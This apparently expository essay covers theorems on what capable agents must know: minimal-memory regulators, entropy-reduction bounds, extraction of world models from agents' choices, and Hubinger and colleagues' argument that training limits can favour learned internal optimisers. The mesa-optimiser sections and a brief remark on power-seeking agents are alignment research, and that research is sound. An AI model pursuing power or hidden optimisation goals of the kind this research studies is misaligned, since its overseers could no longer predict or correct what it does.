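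A tighter memory limit can make a regulator store a different model, not just a less detailed version of the same one. An example from *Natural Abstraction* can be restated with the twelve court cards of a pack. A player sees one card and must later name either its rank, for a prize of 4, or its suit, for a prize of 5. A player who can remember one of three values should remember the rank (jack, queen or king) and win 4 every time. Remembering the suit would win only 3.75 on average, because three values cover only three of the four suits. A player with four values should remember the suit and win 5 every time. A court card's rank gives no information about its suit, so the player with four values should store none of the information that the player with three values stores.

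In that essay's setting, each extra value the memory can take does raise the best attainable pay-off until play is optimal. Its example is a safe that has a five-bit code and explodes if anyone enters the wrong one. A memory with only two values can't hold the whole code, but it still helps because it can record whether the code is 00000. The regulator can then open the safe in that case and leave it alone otherwise.

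### Relaxing the conditions

In a single game whose sure payment is always 0.25, the regulator should bet unless it saw two tails. It can decide as soon as the tosses are over and store only the decision, which takes 0.92 bits. Its expected pay-off is 0.565, the same as with the full record, although it can no longer distinguish a posterior of 0.94 from one of 0.5.

A single game can still force the regulator to keep the posterior if it allows many different answers. Suppose the regulator must state a probability q that the coin is the 0.8 one, and is penalised by (q − s)², where s is 1 for that coin and 0 for the other. Its best answer is its posterior probability for the 0.8 coin, so different posteriors call for different outputs. The fourth condition therefore concerns how finely the best output depends on beliefs, and a variety of games is one way to make that dependence fine enough.

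In the discussion, one commenter summarised this condition as requiring every aspect of the system to matter for optimal performance. Wentworth replied that something can matter without changing the best strategy. For example, if the regulator receives a bonus of 10 whenever the coin is the 0.8 one, regardless of its choice, the coin greatly affects its pay-off, but the bonus gives it no reason to remember anything about the coin. He also stressed that, because of the second stage, a change in beliefs has to alter the best output in only one of the possible games, which is much more plausible than altering it in a game fixed beforehand.

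Two payments are also a rich enough set only because there are so few tosses. After 20 tosses there are 21 possible posteriors, but with payments of 0.25 and 0.75 the regulator needs to store only whether there were more heads, more tails, or equal numbers of each. The numbers are equal in about one run in 500. A regulator that treated a tie as a majority of heads would lose less than 0.0003 on average, and its memory would need only two values.

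Another commenter suggested that power-seeking agents might meet the fourth condition. If power is the ability to achieve many different goals, an agent has to know how well it could do in many different games to judge how much power a course of action would bring. Wentworth answered that he expected such a theorem to hold, though it might be interesting only where the agent observes part of its environment.

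To be exactly optimal, a regulator must play even the rarest game perfectly. Suppose the sure payment is 0.75 with probability ε and 0.25 otherwise. A regulator that remembers only whether it saw two tails plays perfectly when the payment is 0.25 and falls short by 0.065 on average when it is 0.75, so its overall loss is 0.065ε. If ε is one in a million, this loss is negligible, but under the theorem an optimal regulator still needs all three memory values. Real systems are at best nearly optimal, so for them the useful question is how much information a given level of performance requires. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves a memory result based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance.

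If storage carries no penalty, the separating step of the proof still works, so an observer can calculate the posterior from M. But an observer could do the same with a complete recording of X. A regulator that stores everything it sees can play optimally, and the theorem gives no reason to credit it with a model. Any positive penalty on storage makes it worth discarding the order of the tosses, because the order doesn't raise the expected pay-off. A high enough penalty makes it worth discarding the number of heads too. At 0.1 per bit, storing that number adds a penalty of 0.158 and raises the expected pay-off by only 0.065, so the regulator does better to remember nothing.

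The proof assumes that Z, the later data, is independent of both X and S. If Z reveals which coin was tossed, the regulator needs no memory and earns 0.75 on average, more than it could with any memory of the tosses. Braitenberg's vehicles are in a similar position because their sensors supply what they need when they act.

The regulator may need to remember more if Z gives only partial information about the state. Suppose the sure payment is always 0.5, but the regulator sees a third toss just before it chooses. After two heads it should bet regardless of the third toss, and after two tails it should never bet. After one of each, it should bet only if the third toss is heads. So even with a single payment, the regulator has to keep all three values, whereas two would be enough without the extra toss.

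If Z also carries information about X, storing only the posterior on the coin may not be enough. Suppose a message tells the regulator to ignore the first toss because it was misrecorded. Heads-then-tails now counts as a single tail, with a posterior of 0.2, and tails-then-heads counts as a single head, with a posterior of 0.8. A regulator that merged the two records can't tell which one it saw. The theorem applies here only if faults in the record count as part of the system's state, so that M also holds information about them.

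The regulator's designer also has to know how likely each state and each set of data is. One commenter objected that a learner has only estimates of these probabilities, and that a memory trimmed to fit the estimates exactly would overfit them, discarding distinctions that turn out to matter later. The learner should therefore keep somewhat more information than its estimates require. The commenter also noted that a learner might deliberately produce a poor output early on to learn more about the system. The theorem doesn't cover such experiments, because its regulator acts only once, after all the data have arrived.

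Another commenter thought that a neural network's training tasks might never be diverse enough to fully meet the fourth condition, and that the network would gradually store whatever information had mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth called this basically correct but said that applying the theorem to a particular network requires care in deciding which parts count as the system, the regulator, the memory and the two rounds of data. Another suggestion was to work backwards by looking for whatever part of a system's internal state persists from an earlier time until the system acts, and treating that part as a candidate for M.

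### What equivalence to the posterior leaves open

Where the theorem applies, M is a real internal variable and not only a way of describing behaviour. Changing it from "two heads" to "two tails" changes what the regulator does. This comes close to the strongest sense of having a world model, in which the system stores and uses the model. But Li and colleagues also require that a simple function can read the state of the world from the internal variable. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because M can be any code that gives different posteriors different labels.

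The choice of code hardly matters with three labels, but for a system of a thousand variables, M could be a scrambled serial number that takes an enormous table to decode. A linear probe would probably find nothing in it. Wentworth regarded the theorem as a side project and said he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment, rather than just working as a black box that gives the right results.

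*Natural Abstraction* raises a more basic objection, to Wentworth's statement that M has to store exactly the posterior. Suppose the coins instead landed heads with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, as in the earlier example. The posteriors would then be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but the best memory would still be the number of heads. Someone who saw only how the regulator turns tosses into memories could not tell which pair of coins it was built for. The figure of 0.94 is not in M, but the designer can build it into how the regulator responds to M. The essay therefore concludes that the regulator as a whole encodes the posterior, but M alone does not.

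Even the regulator as a whole need not encode the exact figure. With payments of 0.25 and 0.75, its choices after two heads would be the same for any posterior above 0.75. Narrowing the posterior to 0.94 would require sure payments just above and just below that value, as in the betting test described earlier. The theorem guarantees that the regulator distinguishes the cases a Bayesian would distinguish, but it guarantees knowledge of the probabilities only to the precision the games require.

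The theorem also reveals little about dynamics, because M concerns the state that matters for one decision. Suppose someone swaps the coin for the other one with probability 0.1 between the two tosses, and the bet is on the coin in use at the end. Recent tosses now count for more, so the posterior is 0.58 after tails-then-heads and 0.42 after heads-then-tails. With a rich enough set of games, the regulator would have to store different memories for the two sequences. The swap rate affects the rule that turns tosses into memories, but M would need to include the rate only if the regulator had to infer it from X and later games depended on it. The rate would then be part of S.

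A regulator that must keep updating its memory may need to store more. In the game with 20 tosses, storing that heads are ahead is enough if the regulator chooses immediately. If more tosses may come first, it must store how far ahead they are, because otherwise it cannot determine whether two more tails would make the counts equal.

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study memory that has to keep a process going in this way. They want to simplify the simulated environments in which developers could test AI agents before deployment, so their models belong to the tester, not the agent. They define a world model as a process whose current state, together with the agent's current action, determines the probabilities of the next outcome. The complete history of actions and outcomes always meets this definition, and they compare a model that stores all of it to Funes, the Borges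 character who cannot forget.

They show that every model an agent could calculate in real time reduces to a single canonical one, called the ε-transducer. A model that uses quasi-probabilities, which behave like probabilities except that some can be negative, can sometimes be smaller still, but it is harder to interpret. Pressure to save memory over a long process could therefore lead to a model that nobody could read as a set of beliefs. The match between minimal memory and the posterior thus seems partly due to the one-decision setting.

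The theorem does not require the regulator to search. In the coin example, the regulator's strategy fits in a table of six entries, one for each combination of memory and payment, so it can look up its output without comparing options. The theorem limits the information that passes from the early data to the moment of decision, but not the size of the table that turns M and Z into an output. With a thousand possible payments, the table would have 3,000 entries, while M would still need only three values. A limit on description length would penalise such a table. The argument for mesa-optimisers depends on a limit of that kind, which Wentworth's proof does not cover.

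## What good performance alone implies about an agent's knowledge

Wentworth's theorem applies to a regulator that plays optimally and stores as little as it can. Other results drop the storage condition and infer something about an agent's knowledge from its performance alone. Alignment researchers call these selection theorems, because training selects agents for performance and the theorem identifies what other properties those agents have. The weakest implies only that the agent has a few bits of information about the environment's current state, and the strongest implies that it has a nearly complete table of the environment's dynamics.

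### Reducing entropy

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published one of the most general of these results in 2004. An environment starts in a random state X, a controller takes an action A, and the environment moves to a state Y that depends on both. A blind controller chooses its action without any information about X. Earplugs are blind in this sense, whereas noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave. The theorem limits how far any controller can lower the environment's entropy:

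H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

B is the largest reduction any blind controller could achieve under the same dynamics, for any distribution of starting states. Each bit of reduction beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of mutual information between the action and the state.

We can prove the bound by considering each action separately. On the occasions when the controller chose a particular action, a blind controller that always took that action would have had the same effect, so the dynamics removed at most B bits of uncertainty. Knowing the action also reduces an observer's initial uncertainty about X by I(X;A) bits on average. For this observer, the average uncertainty about Y is therefore at most B + I(X;A) bits below the original uncertainty about X. An observer who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about Y, so the same limit applies.

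A guessing game illustrates the theorem. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string too. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player who sees none of the bits should enter anything except 00000. Entering 11111, for example, doubles the probability of 00000 to 2/32 and makes 11111 impossible. A player who sees the first two bits can copy them and guess ones for the rest. This guess is right for four of the 32 strings, and the output is also 00000 when the computer picks 00000, so the probability of 00000 rises to 5/32.

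| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

In this game B is 1 bit. A blind player could lower the entropy by that much if the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, since entering 11111 would then always produce 00000. A player who lowers the entropy from 5 bits to zero must therefore have at least 5 − 1 = 4 bits of information about the computer's string. The player who sees two bits lowers the entropy by only 0.36 bits, which is less than B, so the theorem doesn't show that this player has any information about the string.

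Knowledge doesn't guarantee good performance. A player who sees the whole string and enters its opposite has all 5 bits of information but never matches the string, so the entropy stays at 5 bits.

The one-for-one relation between bits of knowledge and bits of performance also depends on measuring success by entropy. Suppose a sender has a million-bit message to get through a channel that opens only for a random 50-bit password. Guessing the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while knowing it gets all million bits through. Fifty bits of knowledge can therefore improve performance by far more than fifty bits.

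Even where the inequality applies, it covers a single step and requires only that the action depend on the current state. Braitenberg's vehicles, which steer according to the light they currently sense, could satisfy it without storing anything. A theorem about an agent's knowledge of how its environment works has to be based on the agent's whole policy.

### What one optimal policy reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* does this for an agent with a single goal. The environment has n states and m actions, and the agent sees the current state. Its policy is a table with one action for each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The observer starts by treating every set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy earns the most reward.

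The proof first shows that ties between policies have probability zero, then that each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Take two policies and an environment in which the first is best. In every state where they choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. The second policy now does what the first did, so it is best in the altered environment. This swap pairs up the environments and preserves their volume, so the two shares are equal. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of their original volume, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information.

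With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, and the optimal one carries 3 bits. The environment has 12 free parameters, because each of the six combinations of state and action has probabilities for three next states, which must add up to one. Answering one independent yes-or-no question about each parameter would already take 12 bits. The policy reveals only which action is better for this reward in each state.

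The result holds for any reward that varies between states, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a long-run average or, with a minor condition, a total over a fixed number of steps. A reward that looks harder to earn does not require more information. The observer's prior can be non-uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged.

Writing down the policy takes n log₂ m bits, so every bit of the table is information about the environment, but only to someone who knows that the policy is optimal. The proof also covers only policies that are exactly optimal, deterministic and memoryless. The paper leaves open how much information a nearly optimal policy would carry.

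### Recovering the dynamics from an agent's choices

An agent's ability to pursue many goals implies much more about what it knows. Richens and colleagues study environments with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change and every state is reachable from every other. They define a world model as an estimate of those probabilities, that is, of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state.

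The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A simple goal is to reach some state, or take some action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. This definition covers only the agent's competence, not how it learned or whether its preferences are consistent.

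Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7 on each push, and the robot can always close it and try again. Its goal is either to press a green button first and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or to press a red button first and then open it more than k times. The first button it presses commits it to one alternative. After that, it can do nothing to improve its chances except carry out the ten pushes, so for a given k, the right button depends only on how likely the door is to open.

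| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

The experimenter raises k until the robot switches from red to green. An optimal robot switches at k = 7, the median number of openings. The algorithm subtracts one half from this value and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65 for the true probability of 0.7. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state produces a full table of transition probabilities. The experimenter needs to observe only the robot's choices, not its internal workings.

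A less competent agent blurs the switching point. With δ = 0.1, the robot would still have to switch at 7, because pressing the wrong button at 6 or 7 would cost too much. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Longer runs of pushes make up for the blur, since the fraction of pushes that open the door varies less. Richens and colleagues prove that, for a transition with true probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

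|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5, depth n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105. Depth 51 corresponds to 25 attempts, since each attempt takes two simple goals and the opening choice takes one. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9) must handle depth 451 before the theorem guarantees the same accuracy. But for any δ below 1, the bound on the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, so competence over long horizons implies an accurate model even if the agent often fails.

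The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, with the same depth and failure rate, the error may be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent could meet the conditions without knowing that a push breaks the hinge one time in a hundred.

The theorem avoids the objection to Conant and Ashby's result, namely that it counts a constant policy as a model. A robot that always pressed the red button could not succeed at k = 10, because success would require opening the door more than ten times in ten pushes.

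### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound becomes useless at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues show that no other method could do better. A myopic agent, whose goals all concern the next state, needs to know only which action is most likely to lead to the desired states. If every action in a state has the same effects, every policy is optimal for such goals, whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees an optimal myopic policy therefore cannot rule out any value for any single transition probability.

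This seems to conflict with the n log₂ m result, which also covers a reward counted over one step, provided the agent might start in any state. But the two results count different things as information. If a robot prefers the left door to the right one, an observer has reason to think that the left door opens more easily, and this change in beliefs counts towards mutual information. The policy reveals only the order of the two probabilities and doesn't bound either one, so the doors might open with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, or with 0.02 and 0.01.

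Goals with several steps reveal the probabilities because they involve the same event many times. The robot has to compare one number of openings with another, and the answer depends on how likely each opening is. The theorem therefore needs rather special goals. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals in their definition, and they think other sets of simple tasks would probably work too. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* later called this class of goals unnatural and studied ordinary rewards instead.

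### The extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent first explored by acting at random for 500 to 10,000 steps. It then had to choose between goals such as n successes in a row and k failures in a row. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of exploration and measured the average error of the probabilities the algorithm recovered.

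| Steps of exploration | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 50 | Error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so δ equals 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the better-trained agents, whose average failure rate was low. This suggests that requiring competence at every goal is stricter than necessary.

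The experimenters built each agent to estimate the transition probabilities from its exploration and calculate its choices from those estimates. Because these agents had a built-in model, the experiment cannot show that agents without one acquire it. It does show that the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour, since the algorithm was given only the agents' choices. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. Ten thousand steps give about 100 observations for each pair of state and action, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

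### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises shows its preference by how often it takes each first action, so the experimenter looks for the value of k at which the more frequent first action changes.

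This works only if δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its button succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, whatever the door is like, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. Even below one half, the error bound is looser. For P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, it rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a randomised method can be fast and simple, while the known efficient method without randomness uses deeper mathematics.

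Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent reveals its model even if it is competent only at goals with two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. This restriction greatly reduces the number of goals, which otherwise grows doubly exponentially with the depth n, mostly because a goal may combine so many alternatives. Under the restriction, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

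The extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, such an agent can succeed as often as possible by moving at random. It will eventually reach the right state and take the right action there, though it may never be able to tell that it has achieved its goal. Since the goal has no deadline, the delay doesn't reduce its chance of success. Only the first decision, between the two alternatives, requires any knowledge.

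Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals referring to states that the agent cannot see. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal while knowing nothing about the hidden world. A penalty for delay might also make the result false. So the theorem establishes that the agent's choices contain information about hidden dynamics, but largely because the goals directly test for that information.

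### Bets on future observations

*What Capable Agents Must Know* starts from what the agent can observe. It turns each goal into a bet with two sides and measures regret as the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. If the better side wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse side with 1/2 − m, then m is the margin, and an agent that backs the worse side with probability w has regret

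δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.25, the better side wins three times in four and the worse side once in four. An agent that always chose wrongly would lose two thirds of the achievable success rate, so an agent whose regret on this bet is 0.1 can choose wrongly at most 15% of the time. If the margin is close to zero, a wrong choice barely lowers the success rate, and low regret implies little about what the agent knows.

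When the agent sees the full state, this formula leads to a version of the theorem by Richens and colleagues that uses average regret, so a few complete failures no longer invalidate the guarantee, and the agent may randomise. However, this version allows an error that greater depth does not remove. If bets with a margin of at least 0.25 count as informative, the bound on the average error includes a term of 1.5 times the average regret, however many attempts the goals involve. An average regret of 0.02 therefore adds 0.03 to the bound. Some remaining error is to be expected, because an agent can have low average regret while knowing nothing about a few transitions.

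When states are hidden, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, so the paper examines what the agent's memory must distinguish instead of trying to recover the transition probabilities. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may occur in the observations that follow. Before acting, the agent bets on whether the event will occur, and the bet does not affect the environment.

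With the two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the next toss lands heads with probability 0.76 after two heads and 0.24 after two tails. An agent that stores the same memory in both cases must bet on heads equally often in both. If the two cases are equally common, it wins only half its bets, when it could have won 76% of them. Merging histories that call for opposite, confident bets therefore greatly reduces the agent's success rate.

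The paper derives limits on merging from this loss. Suppose that 30% of the tested cases involve merged histories of this kind, that the two histories in each merged pair are equally common, and that the margins are at least 0.25. The agent picks the wrong side in half of those cases, and each wrong choice loses at least two thirds of the achievable success. Its regret is then at least 0.3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.10. By the same calculation, an agent with regret below 0.05 must have merged fewer than 15% of the cases. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this result applies to agents that are only nearly optimal.

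It also shows that the conclusion depends on the tests. After one head and one tail, the next toss is equally likely to land either way, so neither bet is better. An agent that doesn't distinguish this case from two heads, and always bets on heads, does no worse on bets about the next toss. Under the theorem, it would have to distinguish the cases only if some other test had opposite answers for them, each better by a clear margin. An agent can ignore distinctions that don't affect any test without performing worse, however important they are to the environment. A more varied set of tests therefore supports a stronger conclusion about the agent's memory, as a more varied set of games does in Wentworth's theorem.

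### The limits of the recovered model

An agent can know every transition probability in its environment and still be unable to answer some counterfactual questions, which *What Capable Agents Must Know* distinguishes from questions about the effects of interventions. A doctor may know that half of patients recover, with or without a drug. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. Both possibilities fit the same probabilities, so the doctor cannot tell whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. An agent could perform optimally on every test in the paper and still be unable to answer this kind of question.

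The table also need not show whether one feature of a state causes another. If a room's lamp and alarm always come on together after someone presses a switch, an agent can pursue goals about both without knowing which one triggers the other. If someone later disconnected one of them, the agent would need to know. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Coping with new environments thus requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

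### Whether the agent uses the model

Someone can extract information from a policy even if the agent never uses that information as a model. The experiment's environment has 20 states and five actions, so there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With goals that involve 50 attempts, there are 50 values of k to test for each combination. A table of 100,000 yes-or-no entries could hold the right first move for each of these goals, and a small second table could hold directions for returning to each state. The extraction algorithm would recover the same probabilities from an agent using these tables as from one that planned ahead, even though no entry is a prediction and the agent never combines entries to work out anything new.

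Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other particular purpose.

They do defend extraction as evidence, though, by comparing it with probes, which also establish a model by showing that something can recover it. Researchers fit each probe to a particular network with labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the network or in the probe. The extraction algorithm is the same for every agent and environment, and no one trains it on the answers, so the information about the environment must come from the agent's choices. This is a good answer to the worry that the experimenter put the model there, but it does not address the example of the table, because the table's entries do contain the information.

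Richens and colleagues object that the stricter causal test, in which researchers change the supposed model inside a network, risks being circular. They argue that assuming the agent responds consistently to such changes amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model. This is a fair objection to a proof that starts from that assumption, but it has less force against an experiment, because the network may fail to respond as predicted.

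The recovered model can also differ from what the agent believes. The theorem concerns the true dynamics, and an agent that knows them well but plans badly may perform too poorly for the algorithm to recover them. Richens and colleagues show that the algorithm can instead recover the agent's beliefs if the agent's choices are nearly optimal given those beliefs. This version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it cannot show that a model exists.

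Despite this objection, if a policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, whatever produced the policy must have had access to that information. No training method can therefore create a generally competent agent from less data than it takes to learn the environment's dynamics to the same accuracy. Richens and colleagues infer that no method can avoid the difficulty of learning a world model, and that environments too complex or unpredictable to model will limit any agent's competence over long horizons. This argument holds whether the agent stores the information as a model, a table or something in between.

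### What a memory limit adds

These theorems set only a minimum on what an agent must know, so an agent that records everything would satisfy them all. Only a condition of minimal memory, like Wentworth's, rules out such an agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* shows that any two agents with minimal memories and vanishing regret on the same tests must draw the same distinctions between histories, although each may label them differently.

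In the setting of Richens and colleagues, a limit on memory would matter less than a limit on description length, the number of bits needed to specify the policy. The agent sees the current state, so it only has to remember its progress towards the goal, such as how many times a door has opened. Its knowledge of the dynamics is in the policy itself.

Such a limit could lead an agent to compress the table of 100,000 entries. For each transition, an optimal agent chooses the second alternative up to some value of k and the first alternative after that. The switching point determines all 50 entries for that transition and takes about 5.7 bits to store, because it has 51 possible positions. This shrinks the whole table from 100,000 bits to about 11,300. Dividing a switching point by 50 gives an estimate of the transition probability, so the compressed table is a list of the environment's transition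 probabilities, to within the precision of the tests.

The case for compression is stronger if the agent must handle every goal up to a given depth. The number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a full table soon becomes too large for any physical memory, and the agent needs some way to calculate its answers. It would be able to use one stored set of transition probabilities for many goals. But this argument depends on limited storage, which the performance theorems do not assume. For the 100,000 goals in the table, the agent could still answer by comparing k with a stored switching point, without searching through plans.

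## Why limits on training may favour a learned optimiser

In the argument that a bottleneck can produce an optimiser, the bottleneck is the limited amount of information that training supplies. Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory and deliberately gave no concrete examples, because they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They started with a toy model of how to divide a fixed amount of optimisation between training and the system it produces.

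### Dividing the work between training and run time

A system performs well only if something has ruled out the many options that would have gone badly. Hubinger and his co-authors measure this selection in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. The essay *Measuring Optimization Power* applies a similar count to outcomes. It divides the total number of outcomes by the number at least as good as the one achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm. Getting the second best of eight outcomes therefore takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

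Training can select a policy that already contains good responses, or a system that searches for a good response when a situation arises. Similarly, a chess player can memorise the right reply to a position or work it out at the board.

Suppose that training supplies P bits in total and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training spends f(x) bits on a system that can apply x bits of optimisation at run time, and spreads the remaining P − f(x) bits evenly over the N situations. The system doesn't have to spread its x bits in this way, because it can direct all of them at whatever situation it is in. Each situation therefore receives

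(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

The model assumes that training settles on the x that maximises this total. For example, if P = 10,000 and f(x) = 100x, x can be at most 100.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Direct tuning only (x = 0) | Full optimiser (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 100 bits |

With ten kinds of situation, training can tune the response to each one thoroughly, and learning a full optimiser would waste training. With 1,000, direct tuning is spread too thinly, whereas a search learned once helps in every situation. The two approaches break even at 100 kinds of situation (N = 100), because each bit of run-time optimisation takes 100 bits of training, which could otherwise have given each situation 100/N bits. In general, a system with x bits of run-time optimisation beats direct tuning whenever f(x) < Nx, where f(x)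 is the number of bits of training needed to produce that system.

The choice is all or nothing only because f(x) is proportional to x. If f(x) = x², the best choice at N = 100 is x = 50, which leaves 7,500 bits for tuning and gives each situation 75 + 50 = 125 bits, compared with 100 at either extreme. A trained system may therefore combine many tuned responses with a modest amount of search.

Hubinger and his co-authors illustrate the model with evolution. Plants face highly varied conditions, and evolution has to spread its optimisation across all of them, so plants' policies must be simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out responses from what is happening around them, and humans can do this even in environments that none of their ancestors met. Hubinger and his co-authors thought that most machine-learning systems of 2019 were closer to plants, because developers spent far more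 computation on training them than on running them. This made it efficient to do most of the optimisation during training and produce a collection of finely tuned rules of thumb.

Chess, Go and shogi were exceptions, because the best programs used a hand-written tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and replies. The paper suggests that, given realistic limits on computation, a network trained to play chess well without such a search would plausibly have to learn something similar.

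The model also suggests that developers could avoid mesa-optimisers by keeping each system's tasks narrow. In the example, they could replace one system that handles 1,000 kinds of situation with 100 systems that handle ten each. Direct tuning would then give every situation 1,000 bits, but only if each system had its own 10,000 bits of training, which would require 100 times as much training in total.

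### Testing the model's assumptions

The formula assumes that tuning for one situation is useless in all the others. Suppose instead that the 1,000 situations fall into 20 families, and that what works for one member of a family works for the rest. Training can then tune 20 policies with 500 bits each, and direct tuning again beats the full optimiser's 100 bits. Chess has far more positions than any training run could include, but advice such as "castle early" helps in many of them. The comparison therefore depends on how many separate policies good performance requires, which can be much smaller than the number of situations. Hubinger and his co-authors admit that their definition of N is vague, because one can divide the same environment into instances at several levels.

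Search also depends on the situations having something in common. Each maze needs a different sequence of turns, but one search procedure can solve them all because walls always block movement and the aim is always to reach the exit. If each situation had its own rules and aim, the system would need separate information about each before it could compare options. The model is therefore most plausible for environments where the solutions differ but the rules and the aim stay the same.

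The argument also assumes that f doesn't depend on N. Suppose instead that the search needs five bits of information about each kind of situation, such as what the available actions do there. With N = 1,000, this takes 5,000 of the 10,000 training bits, so the rest can provide only 50 bits of run-time optimisation, which is still more than the ten bits from direct tuning. With N = 2,000, the extra information takes all 10,000 bits and leaves none for the search, whereas direct tuning would still supply five bits per situation.

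A system could avoid much of this effort by working out the local rules from what it observes at run time. Hubinger and his co-authors defend the assumption by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. They concede that the effort won't be completely independent of the environment. An efficient search often exploits a particular problem's structure. For example, finding the longest route through a network of one-way streets is easy if no route leads back to where it started, but nobody knows a fast method for every network.

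The formula also adds the bits from training to the bits from search. This is correct if the search chooses among the options that training left. For example, training may narrow 1,024 options to 32, which takes five bits, and the search may then find the best of the 32, which takes another five. But if the search can reject only options that training has already ruled out, the total stays at five.

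Tuning can also make search more powerful, which a simple sum leaves out. With 30 possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. If learned rules of thumb narrow each turn to three promising moves, a program can look 12 moves ahead by examining only 3¹² = 531,441 sequences. The chess and Go programs that Hubinger and his co-authors cite combine search with learned rules of thumb in this way. Search and tuning therefore often complement each other, although the model treats them as alternative uses of the same budget.

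Extra bits do not help once the system already responds as well as it can. If 50 bits are enough to find the best response, then at N = 150 direct tuning supplies enough, with 67 bits per situation, and the full optimiser's 100 bits are no improvement. Search becomes useful only when N exceeds 200, twice the threshold in the original example.

Designers can also provide the search themselves, as they did in chess programs. The paper suggests that this reduces the benefit of learning another search, since the learned system then has to do less of the optimisation. Hubinger added on AXRP that a network inside such a program might still develop its own search if the built-in one were the wrong kind for the problem.

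The model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows that the argument depends on how many separate policies a task requires and how much training it takes to find a search procedure that covers them.

### Search as a compressed policy

The second argument can apply even when there is only one situation. Some tasks require a complicated policy, and training generally favours simpler systems, so it should favour a policy with a short description. A search procedure can describe a complicated policy briefly because it specifies how to find good actions without listing them.

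Hubinger and his co-authors give the example of a system that receives the same maze every time and must output a path from start to finish. Suppose the path passes 10,000 junctions with two possible turns at each. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that explores the maze and marks the junctions it has visited might take 250 characters of code, or 2,000 bits, however long the path is. The program is therefore shorter than the list for any path with more than 2,000 junctions.

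Both programs solve the training maze perfectly, so performance alone does not favour either one. A preference for short descriptions would favour the search program, and so would a tight enough limit on the information training can supply. If training could supply only 5,000 bits, it could not specify all 10,000 turns, but it could still find the search program. The resulting system could solve other mazes too, although it was trained on only one.

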